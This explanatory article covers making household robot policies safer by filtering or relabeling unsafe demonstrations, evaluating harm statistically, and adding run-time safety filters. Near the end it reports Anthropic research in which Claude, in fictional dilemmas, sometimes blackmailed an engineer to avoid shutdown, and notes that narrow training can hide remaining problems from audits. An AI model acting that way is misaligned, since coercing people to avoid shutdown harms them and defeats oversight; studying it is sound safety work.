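| Raters who call the slam worse | Slam's cost minus gentle closing's | Share of slams after weighting |
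|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 3% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 14% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 31% |
| 50% (they can't tell) | 0 | 40% |
| 30% (most prefer speed) | −0.85 | 61% |

At 80% agreement, the robot still slams one drawer in seven. If most raters prefer speed, filtering makes the robot slam drawers more often than the operators did.

The model also doesn't capture why raters disagree. An 80% result could mean that every rater makes a mistake one time in five, or that one rater in five thinks slamming is fine. Collecting more answers makes the 80% estimate more precise but doesn't change the cost difference. Counting only the majority's answer would remove nearly all the slams, even at 60% agreement. That is reasonable if the minority made mistakes, but if they have a different standard, the team has chosen whose standard the robot follows.

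A team can separate these cases by showing each rater some of the same pairs twice. Raters who change their answers are careless or can't see the difference, and clearer video or force readings may help them. Raters who give the same answer both times but disagree with one another have different standards or share a blind spot with part of the group. The team could tell different standards from a blind spot by including a few pairs with a known difference in contact force.

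Training on human preferences, even accurate ones, makes safer behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) distinguishes shifting a policy toward what people judge safer from enforcing a hard constraint. A robot that has learned to prefer closing drawers gently may still push too hard on a jammed one, so its controller also needs a force limit.

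## Relabeling instead of deleting

Relabeling keeps an unsafe demonstration in the training data, along with its useful parts, such as a good grasp. During training, the policy receives a description of how well or how safely the operator did the task, along with the camera images and joint readings. At run time, the robot's software supplies the description of a good episode to elicit good behavior. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents filtering, weighting and conditioning on such descriptions as related ways to turn a reward-maximization problem into an imitation problem.

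### Conditional training

Conditional training changes the cloning loss by one symbol. The plain loss is on the left:

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) \qquad\qquad -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a,m)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s,m)$$

Here $m$ is the label. In the drawer example, where 40 of 100 operators slam, the best plain policy also slams 40% of the time and has a loss of 0.67. If we label every slam "rough" and every other closing "gentle," the best conditional policy always slams after "rough," never slams after "gentle," and has a loss of zero. When given the label "gentle," the robot can therefore close the drawer carefully and still match the demonstrations.

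Real labels contain errors. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive what an ideal policy does with any label:

$$\pi(a\mid s,m)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(m\mid s,a)}{P(m\mid s)}$$

The term $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is how often the demonstrators took action $a$ in situation $s$. The fraction raises or lowers that frequency, depending on whether episodes with that action get the label $m$ more or less often than others. If 40% of closings are slams, and reviewers call 90% of gentle closings "gentle" but also 20% of slams, a policy asked for "gentle" slams 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.62 = 13% of the time.

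Deleting every episode labeled "rough" and cloning the rest also gives 13%, so with unlimited data, a mislabeled slam does the same harm under both approaches. They differ in situations that the "gentle" episodes don't cover, and when someone omits the label or asks for something else.

### The labels in π0.7

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Its training data includes poor demonstrations, failed episodes and test runs of earlier models, as well as good demonstrations. They argue that plain training on such a mixture would average different strategies together, so they add three labels to the text of the robot's instructions:

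- Speed is the length of the episode in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500.
- Quality is a score from 1 to 5 for how well the robot or operator performed the task, with 5 the best.
- Mistake records whether something went wrong in a particular stretch of the episode, such as a failed grasp or the wrong subtask.

The software can calculate speed, but people have to judge quality and mark mistakes. For an episode of peeling vegetables, the labels might read "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps per second, so 8,000 steps take 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

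Rounding the speed label to multiples of 500 steps, or ten seconds, hides small differences. Slamming one drawer saves 3.3 seconds, which is often too little to change the label. But an operator who slams 20 drawers while tidying a kitchen saves 66 seconds, which moves the label by six or seven increments, so the label can still distinguish operators who rush from those who don't.

During training, the software randomly omits all three labels from 15% of examples and also omits each label separately 5% of the time, so the model also learns to act without labels. If these omissions are independent, 73% of examples have all three labels, and any particular label is missing from 19%.

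At run time, Ai and colleagues always ask for quality 5 and no mistake. They set the speed for each task to the 15th percentile of episode length, so the robot aims to finish faster than about 85% of the recorded episodes.

They can also strengthen the labels' effect with a technique called classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the labels. In terms of probabilities, their rule amounts to

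$$\hat\pi(a\mid s,m)\ \propto\ \pi_\theta(a\mid s,m)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

with $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2. An action that the labels make more likely becomes more likely still. In the drawer example, the policy slams 40% of the time without a label and 13% when asked for "gentle." Guidance with $\beta=1.3$ lowers this to 2%, which makes up for most of the reviewers' errors. But guidance exaggerates whatever the request favors. If asking for speed raises slamming from 40% to 70%, the same setting raises it to 92%.

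### What the labels improved

To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained a version of the model without them and compared the two on folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The labeled model did better on every task, with the largest gap in throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The paper charts the results but doesn't give exact figures.

Another experiment comes closer to comparing relabeling with deletion. The developers ranked demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, once with labels and once without. The labeled models kept improving as worse data was added, while the unlabeled ones could get worse. The unlabeled model trained on the best 30% is a filtered model, so for laundry, labels let the developers use data that a filter would have had to remove.

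Neither experiment measured harm, and no task in the paper has a general score for harm to the robot's surroundings. Some of the scoring rules do cover damage. For example, a folded box must have no "major damage," and one of the three points for driving through a doorway is for not bumping into it.

### π\*0.6 and the value of a single action

A label for a whole episode treats its good and bad moments alike. Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π\*0.6, uses a label that can change from moment to moment. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, give the robot a reward of −1 for every step, zero at the end of a successful episode, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the total reward still to come. For a successful episode, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action compares what happened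 over the next 50 steps, or one second, with what the value function expected:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k+V_{t+50}-V_t$$

If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the training text includes "Advantage: positive." Otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative." At run time, the robot gets the positive label. The software omits the label 30% of the time during training, which makes guidance possible here too.

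In the drawer example, this labels the slam positive and the gentle closing negative, unless the slam makes the episode count as a failure. Suppose 100 more steps of work remain after the drawer closes. A gentle closing takes 200 steps, so 300 remain at the start, while a slam takes 35, so 135 remain. If 60% of closings are gentle, the value function predicts 234 remaining steps at the start. One second, or 50 steps, into a gentle closing, 250 steps remain, and the advantage is −50 − 250 + 234 = −66. One second into a slam, 85 remain, and the advantage is −50 − 85 + 234 = 99.

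The threshold determines how much of the data is labeled positive. Amin and colleagues set it to label about 30% of the demonstration data positive in the initial training, and generally about 40% of the robot's own attempts in later training. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%, which favored the fastest progress more strongly. They also labeled every human correction positive, assuming that experts always correct well, so a correction in which an expert wrenched a stuck drawer open would be labeled positive too.

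Training on the robot's own attempts and on corrections more than doubled throughput on the espresso and varied laundry tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues also compared their labels with a gradual form of filtering that gives low-advantage data less weight. The weighted policy succeeded fairly often but was much slower. It also started from a model that had never trained with advantage labels, so the labels at run time may not explain the whole difference.

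Their most relevant experiment for safety targeted the robot's habit of folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, which they counted as a failure. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The main text says it learned this without human corrections, although the appendix lists several hundred correction episodes for the experiment. Either way, the result suggests that the same method could remove slamming if the people judging success counted a slam as a failure.

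Labels don't always help. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a simulated arm to move a chess king between named squares, then retrained it with 1,000 of its own attempts added to 1,000 demonstrations. Neither advantage labels nor keeping only the successful attempts gave a measurable gain over plain cloning. They ran each policy 1,000 times, which makes small differences visible:

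| Request to the same policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Positive label | 30% |
| Positive label, guidance of 1.5 | 31% |
| Positive label, guidance of 2.5 | 23% |
| No label | 26% |
| Negative label | 24% |

Asking for bad behavior lowered success by only six points. If a harm label had so little effect, asking for "no harm" would hardly protect the glasses. The label might affect slamming more, because a policy can easily reproduce the choice to push hard, while a failed grasp in the chess task could come from an error of a few millimeters. The study also covered one task, with one training run per setting, and left out the human corrections and the initial training with labels that Amin and colleagues used.

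The drop at the higher guidance setting is consistent with a warning from Amin and colleagues that strong guidance can push a robot to the edge of what it has learned and cause "overly aggressive motions." A developer who increases the guidance to compensate for a weak safety label could therefore make the robot rougher.

### Adding a label for harm

None of π0.7's three labels is specifically about harm. An annotator might lower the quality score for a broken glass, but the paper defines quality only as how well the task was done, and its examples of mistakes are failures of skill. A fast episode can be unsafe even though, as the paper notes, faster episodes are often better, for instance because they contain fewer mistakes. The standard settings always specify high speed.

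Suppose a team has four recordings of someone putting glasses in a drawer and tidying the counter. Reviewers score them from video, and a colleague inspects the glasses afterward to fill in a harm label.

| Episode | What the operator did | Speed | Quality | Mistake | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rushed and slammed the drawer, cracking a glass inside | 2,000 | 5 | No | Yes |
| B | Worked carefully | 3,000 | 5 | No | No |
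| C | Dropped a spoon, picked it up and finished carefully | 3,500 | 3 | Yes | No |
| D | Knocked over a glass, which chipped, and finished slowly | 4,000 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

A policy that had learned these labels perfectly would respond to requests as follows. The shortest episode stands in for the 15th percentile.

| Request | Behavior it selects |
|---|---|
| Speed 2,000, quality 5, no mistake | A |
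| Quality 5, no mistake | A or B |
| Quality 5, no mistake, no harm | B |
| Speed 3,000, quality 5, no mistake, no harm | B |
| Speed 2,000, quality 5, no mistake, no harm | No episode matches |

The request in the top row follows π0.7's settings and selects the slam. The bottom row adds "no harm" to that request, and no operator fulfilled the combination. The training data therefore doesn't determine whether the robot will work at B's pace or slam like A. A team could avoid the conflict by calculating the 15th percentile from harmless episodes only, which here gives 3,000 steps and selects B.

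*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* resolves such conflicts in the training data. It makes up requests that pair a low limit on harm with an unattainably high reward. For each request, it finds the episode with the highest reward within that limit and adds a copy labeled with the impossible request. Here, the team would add a copy of B labeled "speed 2,000, no harm," and the robot would learn to go slower than requested whenever speed and safety conflict. The team has to choose this priority, since adding a copy of A with that label instead would teach the robot to put speed ahead of safety.

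### Experiments that compare relabeling with deletion

The same paper comes closest to a direct comparison on safety. It labels every moment with the reward and cost still to come, and compares policies trained on these labels with one cloned only from safe episodes. Simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots had to run fast or drive in circles without breaking a speed limit or leaving a safe area. In the table, the best episode in the data has a reward of 100, and a cost above 1 exceeds the safety limit.

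| Training method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion: clone safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 |
| Simple cost label | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| Full method | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| Full method without the impossible requests | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| Full method with one fixed action per situation | 86.0 | 4.55 |

The policy trained with the simple label exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks, even though it was instructed to stay within the limit. The full method stayed within the limit on every task and earned 17% more reward than deletion, with the largest gain on a drone task where deletion had produced a very cautious policy. However, its cost was almost twice that of deletion. The full method is therefore better if any cost below the limit is acceptable, but a team that wants as little harm as possible would choose deletion.

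Bai and colleagues explain why a simple label can fail. They prove a bound on the gap between the requested and actual results that grows with $\frac{1}{\alpha}+2$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that a demonstrator achieves the requested combination of reward and cost. If 60% of episodes are both productive and safe, this factor is 3.7. If only 1% are, it is 102. Labels are therefore least reliable when safe, successful episodes are rare, which is also when deletion leaves the least data.

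Even the full method doesn't always produce the requested cost. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested policies trained with it at different requested costs. Some exceeded the request, some were far too cautious, and some did both at different settings. A robot asked for "at most five points of damage" may therefore exceed that limit, so the setting needs testing.

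All these safety comparisons used simulated robots that did not handle objects. No published experiment appears to compare harm labels with deletion for household tasks that people demonstrated. The abstract of the OopsieVerse paper mentions "damage-conditioned imitation learning," but Balaji and colleagues used damage only to select demonstrations and never gave a cloned policy a damage label. Their data would suit the missing experiment, which could train a policy on all the demonstrations with the damage scores as labels and compare its safe completion rate with that of the filtered policies.

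A real-robot study of a different labeling problem shows how deletion can hurt a policy's performance. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) removed demonstrations whose written instruction didn't match what the operator did. Average success rose from 73.8% to 78.8%, but the policy trained on the remaining data placed objects successfully only 40.0% of the time. The paper attributes the low placement rate to losing examples of precise movement, which were useful even with the wrong instruction.

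### Whether relabeling keeps recoveries

The main argument for relabeling is that it keeps such movements, including recoveries, in the training data. But if an operator knocks and chips a bottle and then catches it, a single label of "harm: yes" for the whole episode also covers the catch. A robot that always gets the request "harm: no" has then never trained on that request with a falling bottle. It may still catch the bottle, since networks often transfer skills between labels, but the labeling makes this less likely.

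Labeling shorter stretches of a demonstration avoids this problem. The team can mark the knock as harmful and the catch as harmless, much as π0.7's mistake label applies only to part of an episode. The team needs to know when the harm happened, as it would to filter out single moments.

Relabeling also makes it easier to change how much damage is acceptable. If a team deletes every demonstration with more than five points of damage and later decides that three is the right limit, it has to filter and train again. With a numerical damage label, it can set the same model's damage target to three. A household with small children could set a lower target than a workshop. This only works for harm that the label already measures. If the team later realizes that carrying water over a laptop is dangerous, it has to label those episodes and retrain.

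### When the label is missing or wrong

A policy trained on relabeled demonstrations can still produce the unsafe behavior, and it relies on the harm label at run time to avoid it. If a software fault drops the label, the policy reverts to the mix of safe and unsafe behavior in its training data. Suppose a thousand robots each close ten drawers a day, the label is missing 1% of the time, and the policy slams the drawer in 40% of those cases. That makes 40 slams a day, even if the label works perfectly whenever it is present. A policy trained without any slams doesn't depend on the label in this way, although drift can still lead to accidents.

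A user can also request harmful behavior. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could act against the habits in its data by telling it to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. It followed these instructions much better than earlier models did. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a request for gentle behavior to override a common bad habit, but an impatient owner who found the speed setting might use the same ability to make the robot rush.

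Unsafe habits can also spread to later models. π0.7 trained on episodes that π\*0.6 produced while learning to work faster. If a robot discovers an unsafe shortcut during such training and nobody labels it as harmful, the next model can learn it as an example of fast, high-quality work.

Some of these risks have simple remedies. The robot's maker can lock the harm label in software, so that owners can change the speed but not the permitted harm. During training, it can also omit the harm label only from harmless episodes, so that the policy learns to behave safely when the label is missing. Nobody appears to have tested this second remedy, and it would weaken guidance, which relies on a contrast between behavior with and without the label.

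A team can also combine deletion and relabeling. Deleting an episode that shows only a violent slam breaking glasses loses almost no useful data. An episode with a small knock and a good recovery is worth keeping, with the knock and the recovery labeled separately. Deletion is the more cautious default when people could be harmed, because a missing label could lead to an injury. The extra data may be worth the risk if the worst outcome is a scratched drawer.

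## Testing whether the robot became safer

Deleting slams from the data doesn't prove that the robot has stopped slamming drawers. To find out, a team has to run the trained robot and count the harm it does. A fair test needs these steps:

- Before training, write down the harm limit, the starting scenes, the number of rollouts and the statistical test.
- Train policies on the filtered demonstrations, on all the demonstrations, and on random subsets the same size as the filtered set.
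- Repeat each training several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training.
- Report completion and safe completion separately, and count harm in failed rollouts too.
- Measure harm in a way that the filter did not use.

### Completion, safe completion and harm in failed runs

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, on eight tasks in OopsieVerse. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 4% of attempts.

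| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Move food from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% | 71 |

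The paper reports 30 attempts per task, but every rate is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with 25 attempts. If there were 25, GR00T opened the microwave door 23 times and avoided damage once. The stove's health score of 0.2 may have been printed as a fraction by mistake, in which case it would be 22 on the same scale as the others.

Here a run counted as safe only if it did no damage, which is stricter than the five-point limit in the filtering experiments. Some unsafe runs may therefore have done only slight damage, although the low average health suggests that many did much more.

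These two rates don't measure harm done in failed runs. In the food-moving task, completion and safe completion were both 20%, so every success was safe, but average health across all runs was only 29. If the safe runs kept a health of 100, the failed runs must have averaged about 11. A robot can crush the food and still fail the task, so a team should also report the share of all rollouts that did harm.

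The results show how much damage a completion rate can leave out, but not whether rough demonstrations caused it. GR00T had no task-specific training, and a model trained on these tasks might be gentler. An older model called π0 was less skilled than GR00T but no safer. On the four tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, π0 completed 17.5% of attempts and none safely, while GR00T completed 73% and 18% safely.

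### Choosing the comparisons

Suppose a filter removes all 40 slams from 100 demonstrations. Training on a random 60, a control missing from the OopsieVerse experiment, shows what losing 40 demonstrations does by itself. These completion rates are invented:

| Training data | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 demonstrations | 95% | 95% |
| Random 60 | 86% | 94% |
| Filtered 60 | 85% | 85% |

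In result A, the filtered policy completes fewer tasks mostly because it has less data, so recording more gentle closings should help. In result B, the deleted episodes contained a skill that the others didn't, perhaps how to free a stuck drawer. Recording more gentle closings of ordinary drawers wouldn't replace that skill, but recording demonstrations of recovery from such problems might.

Xu and colleagues note that researchers who claim to have kept performance with less data need to specify how much loss is acceptable. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large loss. For a household robot, a team could commit in advance to reducing harm by at least half while lowering task completion by no more than five percentage points.

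Two sets with the same number of demonstrations can contain different amounts of data. If a gentle closing lasts 200 steps and a slam lasts 35, the 60 filtered episodes contain 12,000 steps, while the 60 random episodes, which include about 24 slams, contain about 8,000. Training on a second random subset with as many steps as the filtered set would test whether this difference affects the results.

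### Fixing the protocol

Xu and colleagues' ten-point gain became a one-point loss under a different protocol, which is a good reason to settle the details of a test in advance. Safety tests involve even more choices that can be adjusted afterward, such as whether a scratched counter counts as harm. Even ordinary success is often poorly reported. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 give the number of trials behind a success rate. The 98 papers that give a success criterion all use different ones.

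*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes a protocol that would suit a safety test. The researchers ran every policy from the same starting scene, in random order, before moving on to the next scene. The evaluator used an image of the intended scene, laid over the live camera view, to put each object back in place. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. In a kitchen safety test, one of the questions could be whether water touched the laptop.

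Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world rollouts. They disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.3% of cases and with answers to individual questions in 6.25%. Errors of that size hardly affect a comparison between 75% and 15%, but they are far too large for measuring a harm rate of 0.1% by eye.

### How many rollouts

Suppose a robot does no harm in 30 rollouts. If its true harm rate is $p$, the chance of 30 clean rollouts in a row is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives

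$$p = 1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095$$

At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only harm rates above 9.5%. A quick approximation of this limit is $3/n$ for $n$ trials without harm, which gives 10% here. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

When some trials do cause harm, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which reports robot results from ten trials each, writes it as

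$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of trials and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In OopsieVerse's real-robot trial, the filtered policies behaved unsafely in 3 of 20 trials. The formula gives $(0.246\pm0.184)/1.192$, or 5% to 36%. For the unfiltered policies, with 15 unsafe trials of 20, it gives 53% to 89%.

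The intervals don't overlap, but the filtered policies could still be unsafe in one trial in three. If all three of their unsafe trials were among the ten that involved pouring water, the interval for pouring alone is 11% to 60%.

Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 356 independent trials per policy. The same calculation gives ten trials per policy for unsafe rates of 75% and 15%, but 686 for 15% and 10%. A lab can therefore show with few trials that a good filter beats no filter, but it may not be able to run enough to find out which of two good filters is better.

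Stopping an evaluation early can reduce the number of trials, but it requires a statistical test designed for it. A team that checks an ordinary significance test at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first positive result, raises its chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that allows early stopping without this problem and needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods. The test also accepts graded scores, which often distinguished between policies sooner than success-or-failure results did. A safety team could use the amount of damage as the score.

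### One harm per thousand

At a harm rate of one per thousand drawer closings, a thousand robots that each close ten drawers a day would break something ten times a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one per thousand, a team needs $n$ rollouts without harm, where $0.999^n\le0.05$, which gives 2,995. At 34 seconds per drawer closing, including the reset, this takes about 28 hours. If the robot does harm once, the team needs about 4,700 rollouts in total, and if twice, about 6,300.

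The robot must be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true harm rate were one in a thousand rollouts, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 rollouts without harm, compared with 74% if the rate were one in ten thousand.

These calculations assume independent trials, but Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or run continuously. A claim about kitchens in general also requires trials in many kitchens, because three thousand closings of one drawer in one laboratory support a claim only about that drawer.

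### Repeating the training

More rollouts measure one trained policy more precisely, but they don't show whether training on the same data again would produce a similar policy. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) notes that a Wilson interval describes uncertainty in one policy's trials, not the variation between training runs.

That variation can be large. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, four times on the same 200 episodes, changing only the random seed. The four policies started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%.

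A robot can't break anything if it never starts. If each rollout that starts has a 40% chance of harm, the least active of these policies would average 0.8 harmful rollouts in ten, and the most active would average four. A team that trained once with a filter and once without could mistake this difference for the filter's effect.

A single policy's results vary from one test to the next. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same saved policies twice on the same ten object placements and got different scores.

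With $k$ training runs and $n$ rollouts of each, the standard error of the average harm rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{kn}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical variation between training runs. Suppose that is ten percentage points, the harm rate is 20%, and the team can afford 600 rollouts.

| Training runs | Rollouts of each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 10.1 |
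| 3 | 200 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 30 | 2.8 |

Twenty training runs may cost too much for a large model, but three runs with 200 rollouts each are clearly better than one run with 600.

### How a filter can pass the test and fail

A robot can pass every rollout because the test leaves out the situations where it is dangerous. Suppose drawers jam in 2% of closings at home but never in the laboratory, and the robot breaks a glass in half of those jams. Its harm rate at home is then 1%, ten times the claimed limit, even after 3,000 clean laboratory rollouts. Filtering could have caused the problem by deleting the only demonstrations with a stuck drawer, and distribution shift could take the robot into other situations nobody demonstrated.

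Testers can solve this by creating such situations on purpose. In 100 trials with jammed drawers, this robot would almost certainly break something. If another robot broke nothing in 100 such trials, its harm rate in jams would probably be below 3%. Jams make up 2% of closings, so they would then add at most about 0.06 percentage points to its overall harm rate.

A filter can also remove only the harm that the team measures and make other harm more common. In the earlier example, labeling only slams made carrying a jug over a laptop more common. The test may miss the same harm that the filter missed. If a team uses DamageSim to track a laptop but not a phone on the same desk, the trained robot could still carry the jug over the phone and get a perfect result on a test that also tracks only the laptop.

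The test therefore needs a measure of harm separate from the filter's. If the filter used simulated damage, a team could run the robot around real eggs and cheap glasses, record peak force with a wrist sensor, and photograph the whole room before and after each rollout. Someone who doesn't know which policy ran could then look for damage, including to objects nobody thought to list.

### A comparison with language models

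Researchers at Anthropic ran into a similar problem with their language model, Claude. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of similar dilemmas and removed the responses in which the model took the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining examples reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%.

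Training on examples with better ethical reasoning reduced misbehavior on the test to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes the remaining problems harder to detect. They got better audit results from a much smaller dataset in which the model advised people facing their own ethical dilemmas.

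A robotics team that filters demonstrations with a damage score and then tests the robot with the same score in the same kitchen may also improve the score more than the robot's behavior. The team needs a separate test that wasn't used to choose the data.

The causes are less alike. Kutasov and colleagues think the model reverted to what it had learned in earlier training, including from stories about badly behaved AIs. A large vision-language-action model also has earlier learned behavior, from training on many other people's demonstrations, but a small robot policy trained from scratch on filtered demonstrations has none. The remedy doesn't carry over easily either. A language model can learn from explanations of why an action is wrong, but no one has shown that explaining why glasses break would make a robot push more gently.

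Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training makes sense for some narrow problems. Filtering may be able to fix a problem as narrow as slamming one kind of drawer, but carelessness around fragile objects is much broader.

### Run-time safety filters

A run-time safety filter checks the policy's actions while the robot is moving and changes or stops the dangerous ones. It doesn't alter the training data.

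A common type uses a control barrier function, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as fast to compute and minimally invasive. Let $h$ be the robot's distance from an obstacle, less a safety margin. The filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

so the robot must approach more slowly as it gets closer. With $\alpha=2$ per second, it may approach at 0.2 meters per second when it is 0.1 meters from the margin, and at 0.02 when it is 0.01 meters away.

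The drawback is that such a filter can push the robot sideways into positions that no demonstration covered. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this with path-consistent filtering, which slows or stops the robot without taking it off the policy's intended path. Their system, PACS, works as follows:

1. The policy outputs a sequence of actions, and PACS turns it into a smooth path that the robot can physically follow.
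2. Up to 1,000 times a second, PACS calculates where the robot could be if it continued briefly and then braked to a stop along that path.
3. It also calculates everywhere a person nearby could reach in that time, given limits on human speed and on sensor error.
4. If the two regions don't overlap, the robot continues. If they do, it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

The system's safety proof relies on the robot always having a checked stopping motion available. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing down doesn't in itself give it unfamiliar inputs.

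For tasks that involve touching a person, PACS allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough. The limit is 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 for a hand that the robot could trap, and 0.001 near the eyes. If the moving part of the arm had an effective mass of 3 kilograms, the corresponding speed limits would be about 0.42, 0.10 and 0.03 meters per second.

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a real arm, with 30 rollouts per condition.

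| Task and policy | Completed, no filter | Completed safely, no filter | Completed safely, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks beside a person | 77% | 0% | 80% |
| Take a block from a hand | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Take a block from a hand (SmolVLA) | 77% | 0% | 80% |
| Feed a person | 63% | 0% | 63% |

Completion hardly changed, because every run that PACS completed was also safe. With a filter based on a control barrier function, the robot completed only 43% of runs on the sorting task. It often failed because the filter pushed the arm into positions from which the policy couldn't recover.

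The 0% figures mean that the robot broke the safety rule at some point in every run, for example by moving when a collision was possible, not that it hit someone each time. PACS enforces that same rule, so its perfect record mainly confirms that the system worked as designed. The measured feeding trials used a printed face, and a separate demonstration used a real person.

The experiment didn't include a policy trained on safety-filtered demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much cleaner data would have helped. But clean data can't replace a run-time filter like PACS. Deleting bad demonstrations removes poor reactions to a moving hand without adding good ones, and no dataset covers every way a child might reach into a drawer. *VLPSA* (2026), which presents another run-time filter, argues that safety trained into a policy depends on how well the policy learned it, so there is no independent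 guarantee in positions the policy hasn't encountered. PACS does give a guarantee, as long as its assumptions about sensors and human speed hold.

Run-time filters also have limits. PACS needs to know where people and objects are, and Römer and colleagues designed it for moving obstacles, leaving stationary ones to future work. It wouldn't stop a robot from holding a jug above a laptop, because nothing is about to collide. A team could add a rule for liquids, but *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* notes that changing what counts as unsafe usually means redesigning or retraining the filter.

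A household robot therefore needs both clean data and a run-time filter. Its developers should test the policy with the filter on and, where that is safe, with it off, and should count how often the filter intervenes. If the filter brakes the arm in 40% of drawer closings, the policy is still producing commands that would slam the drawer, and the glasses are safe only while the sensors work.
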